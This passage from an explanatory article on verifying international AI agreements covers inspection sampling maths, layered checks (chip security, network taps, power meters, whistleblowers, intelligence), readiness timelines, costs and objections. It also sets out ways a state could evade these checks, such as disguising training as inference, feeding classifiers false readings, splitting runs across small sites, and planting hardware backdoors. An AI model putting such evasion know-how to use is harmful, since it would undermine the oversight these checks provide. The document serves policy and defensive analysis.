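chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − chips in the run ÷ all chips)^chips inspected

The run is hardest to catch when it uses few chips for a long time. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of 10^25 FLOP that lasts a year:

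1. At its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 completes about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.
2. The run therefore needs at least 321 chips, or 0.32% of the total.
3. A single random inspection has a 99.68% chance of missing them.
4. After 717 inspections, the chance that all of them have missed is down to 10%.

Shavit gives a similar figure, 771 chips a year, for a run of about this size. Larger runs are easier to catch, but the number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the number of chips where the run could be hidden.

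| Size of the secret run | Inspections among 100,000 H100s | Inspections among 20 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 717 | 144,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 71 | 14,400 |

(These figures give a 90% chance of detection. A run with 8-bit numbers could use half as many chips, which would roughly double the inspections.)

Shavit estimated in 2023 that the system would need 232 inspectors worldwide. Each inspector would have to check about 620 chips a year to reach 144,000 inspections. The last column roughly matches today's world total of AI computing power.

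The arithmetic assumes that every inspected chip has an accurate log of its use, but the H100 has no sealed log. Methods for proving that a training transcript is genuine are also immature. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, current versions rely on rules of thumb and nobody has proved them secure.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, most of them at the research institute RAND, describes a broader system. The verifier has to confirm that declared jobs happened as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no hidden data centres.

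A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest one. If inspectors had a 99% chance of spotting a false record but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheater would build one.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | What it adds | What is not ready or remains uncertain |
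|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most direct view of what a chip does | Protection against the chip's owner; flawed chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Evidence from separate devices that both sides can inspect | Taps for the fastest links, and software to compare the traffic with declared jobs |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-runs | A check that works with existing chips | Suitable sensors, trusted clusters, and good estimates of the time and power each job should need |
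| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any kind of violation | Whether anyone who knows will speak |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies that reveal a violation even if nobody volunteers it | Whether staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence that does not depend on the operator's cooperation | Whether other countries will believe it |

The last three could start soonest because they need little new technology. Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly meet inspectors in person, so that a government could not easily stop employees from reporting. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few closely watched people, and such a project may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

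If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were independent, together they would have an 87.5% chance of catching it. Independent failures are plausible for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so for two devices from the same factory, because one compromised supplier could defeat both.

Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement to the six layers because it identifies only the general kind of job, such as training, while a rule might allow some training runs and forbid others.

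### What could be ready soon

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long governments would need to prepare each method. The April 2026 taxonomy in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods on a four-point scale. "Deployable" methods exist now, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

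| Method | Time needed, according to Scher and Thiergart | Rating in the 2026 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Under 1 year | Deployable |
| Chip register | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative if built into chips |
| Classifying jobs | Under 2 years, with supervised recordings | Deployable for cooperative customers, near-term against evasion |
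| Locating chips by signal delay | 2–4 years | Near-term |
| Re-running declared training | 1–5 years | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | 2–5 years | Requires R&D |

The two sources largely agree that the methods that could start soonest rely on site visits and record-keeping, while those that could prove what a chip did without exposing its code need years of work. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can substitute for technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read the code on a cluster do not need a guarantee processor, but few governments would let a rival read their code.

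The taxonomy bases its favourable rating for classification on the 95% figure from the MIT data, which included only training jobs. The 2026 tests support the rating better.

The most unusual early option is to limit data flow. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A chatbot could still send text, but groups could not exchange gradients quickly enough to train a large model together.

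The limit on how fast each group of chips can send data has to be very low to work. At 1 GB per second, a group training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need 140 seconds to send its gradients after each five-second step. But if it exchanged data only once every 500 steps, as some developers do over the internet, it would lose only about 5% of its time. At 2 MB per second, each exchange would take 19 hours. The lower limit would still allow text services, because 128 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second produce a total of about 1.2 MB of text per second. It would rule out most image and video services, though, and better compression of gradients could eventually make even this limit too loose.

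Time is also limited for methods that need new chips. Governments can demand new features most easily while only a few companies make advanced chips. The taxonomy estimates that this leverage could weaken between about 2032 and 2036, roughly when features that developers start working on now would become widespread.

### Why opinions on classification differ

In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was about 98% accurate, and Kimpson's power monitor detected almost all training on one GPU. Scher and Thiergart, however, doubt that simple classification would work against a state.

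Much of the difference lies in who is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that might spend billions of dollars evading the rules. They think it could disguise training as inference with a slowdown of perhaps 20%, but they want verification to make cheating at least 100 times more expensive. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did much worse on unfamiliar disguises, and a government could also feed it false readings.

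Scher and Thiergart themselves recommended the kind of supervised recordings of declared work that Kimpson's monitor relies on. In their version, an inspector reads the code while the operator runs its usual jobs, and records measurements such as power. The inspector needs to see the code again only if the jobs or readings change. Scher and Thiergart are therefore pessimistic mainly about classification without such access. Kimpson's result suggests they were right to prefer supervised recordings, but it covers only one GPU running one small model.

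Verifying a treaty also requires more than a classifier that does well in tests. In the sampling example, a run of 10^25 FLOP occupied 0.32% of the chips for a year. A classifier that is right 98% of the time leaves 2% of chip time in doubt, which is more than enough to hide that run. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as re-runs, to account for the doubtful time.

### A domestic regulator and two rival states

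The right system depends on who might cheat. A company evading a domestic rule can change its software or split its jobs, but is unlikely to dismantle chips in a laboratory. A state could dismantle a few chips, but hardly thousands. The taxonomy describes a backdoor that a state inserts during manufacture as the more serious danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

| What the system needs | Regulator supervising cloud companies | Rival states checking each other |
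|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing power meters, chip counters and network monitors | Sensors or taps that both sides have examined, cameras, and a trusted cluster |
| Access | Billing records, customers' declarations and occasional visits | Regular entry to data centres, and brief access to code |
| Staff | Analysts at each provider and technical staff at the regulator | Inspectors, hardware specialists, interviewers and escorts |
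| Baseline recordings | Labelled jobs for each type of chip, pooled by providers | Declared jobs that inspectors watch, with new recordings after major changes |
| Response to an alarm | The provider questions the customer and reports unexplained cases | The states follow steps that they agreed in advance |
| Confidentiality | Only the kind and size of a job leave the provider | Models and data stay at a secure site that releases little more than "pass" or "fail" |

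(The middle column partly follows Heim and colleagues' proposals for cloud companies. The last mainly combines the proposals of Baker and colleagues with those of Scher and Thiergart.)

A domestic regulator could begin with a small staff. In the earlier example, a provider that checked only its 150 large jobs had 52 alarms to follow up. If each took two days, which is a guess, one analyst could handle them all in about five months. Customers have a contract with the provider and are subject to domestic law, so if they don't answer questions, the provider can suspend their accounts or the regulator can fine them.

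Between rival states, an alarm can cause a diplomatic crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, closer monitoring of the suspicious site, a temporary pause of the cluster and finally partial penalties. The number of alarms has to be very low, because even one false alarm per GPU per year would produce about 55,000 a day across 20 million GPUs.

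*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a system for this setting that relies mainly on network taps. The operator commits to its records in advance, and isolated machines then check random samples. Several different machines repeat the calculations, so a backdoor in one cannot decide the result.

A related essay, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that such a system does not have to be perfect, because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it even once. It is deterred when:

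chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

If the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty for getting caught has to be more than 3.3 times the gain to deter cheating. That may be achievable when the gain is an ordinary commercial advantage, but it is much harder if a government believes that the first country to build a far more powerful AI will dominate the others. The essay also raises the problem of plausible deniability. A mismatch between a record and a re-run could be a technical fault, so a cheater can always claim that it is.

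### What it would cost

Published cost estimates cover only parts of a system, and they vary enormously. The taxonomy cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for servers that locate chips by signal delay. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the equivalent of 20 million H100s would cost $600 billion.

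This is a strong argument for putting the monitoring equipment outside the chip. If a power sensor cost $100 to make and install, which is again a guess, 20 million would cost $2 billion. Baker and colleagues note that using one sensor per server rack would require far fewer sensors but give less precise measurements.

Research budgets have been small by comparison. Baker and colleagues listed $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors and related hardware in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based methods in general after an announcement in 2025. Even the higher total, $14.1 million, would buy only about 470 H100s.

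### Objections to monitoring

Critics worry that governments would use a monitoring system for other purposes. The taxonomy cites warnings that oppressive officials could misuse chip registers, and that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors. Baker and colleagues respond by limiting their system to jobs that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exclude individuals and most companies. But Scher and Thiergart fear that an operator could spread a run over many small data centres, and think inspectors may need to monitor sites with only hundreds of chips. A government that takes this danger seriously would find it harder to convince small users that it will leave them alone.

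The monitors could also be a security risk. A network tap has access to valuable data, and a rival could build a hidden transmitter into it or use it to sabotage the cluster. Baker and colleagues would make the devices as simple as possible, publish their designs and let the operator take random samples apart. They would also keep the devices off the internet, so that nobody could easily send a command to thousands of them at once. These precautions seem adequate for a power sensor that releases a few numbers, but they seem much harder to apply to a device that reads all the traffic between chips.

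With remote off-switches, a country that imports its chips would also be giving someone else the power to shut down its data centres. Some proposals would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but the taxonomy finds no detailed design for this. Monitoring does not depend on off-switches, so a treaty could leave them out.

Better algorithms pose a different problem because they steadily reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. If a developer could reach the same capability with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, the secret run in the sampling example would need only 32 of the 100,000 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 7,000 chips instead of 717. Baker and colleagues accept that no system can permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. They want to monitor the most advanced models so that governments have time to prepare defences before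 others can build similar models. This aim is reasonable, but it justifies monitoring only if governments use that time to prepare.

Monitoring would also burden people who do not work on AI. A climate laboratory that runs a simulation on 5,000 H100s may have to declare it, store records and let inspectors rerun part of it, because otherwise anyone could describe a training run as climate research. The taxonomy cites a warning that lowering thresholds to catch small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

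Scher and Thiergart would exempt most CPUs and most GPUs not meant for data centres. They also suggest housing AI chips separately from other computers and from military sites, so that inspectors have less reason to enter military sites or buildings that house other computers. This would spare a bank or hospital that now shares a building with an AI company from inspections, but would not help the climate laboratory, which needs the same chips.
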